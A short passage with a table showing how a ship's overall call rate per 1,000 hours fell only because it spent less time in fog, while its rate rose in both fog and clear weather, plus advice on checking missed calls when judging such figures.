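| | Calls in fog | Calls in clear weather | Calls per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 20 in 100 hours | 9 in 900 hours | 29 |
| Second half | 6 in 20 hours | 12 in 980 hours | 18 |

The ship's overall call rate fell by more than a third because it spent less time in fog, even though it called more often per hour in both fog and clear weather. A rising rate can be just as misleading, since a ship that has begun to call about tows it used to misread is safer than before.

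A company that wants credit for fewer calls should therefore show that needless calls have fallen in the same weather and traffic, while late and missed calls have not risen. Missed calls are the hardest to count, so the contract should include funding for the random checks that find them.
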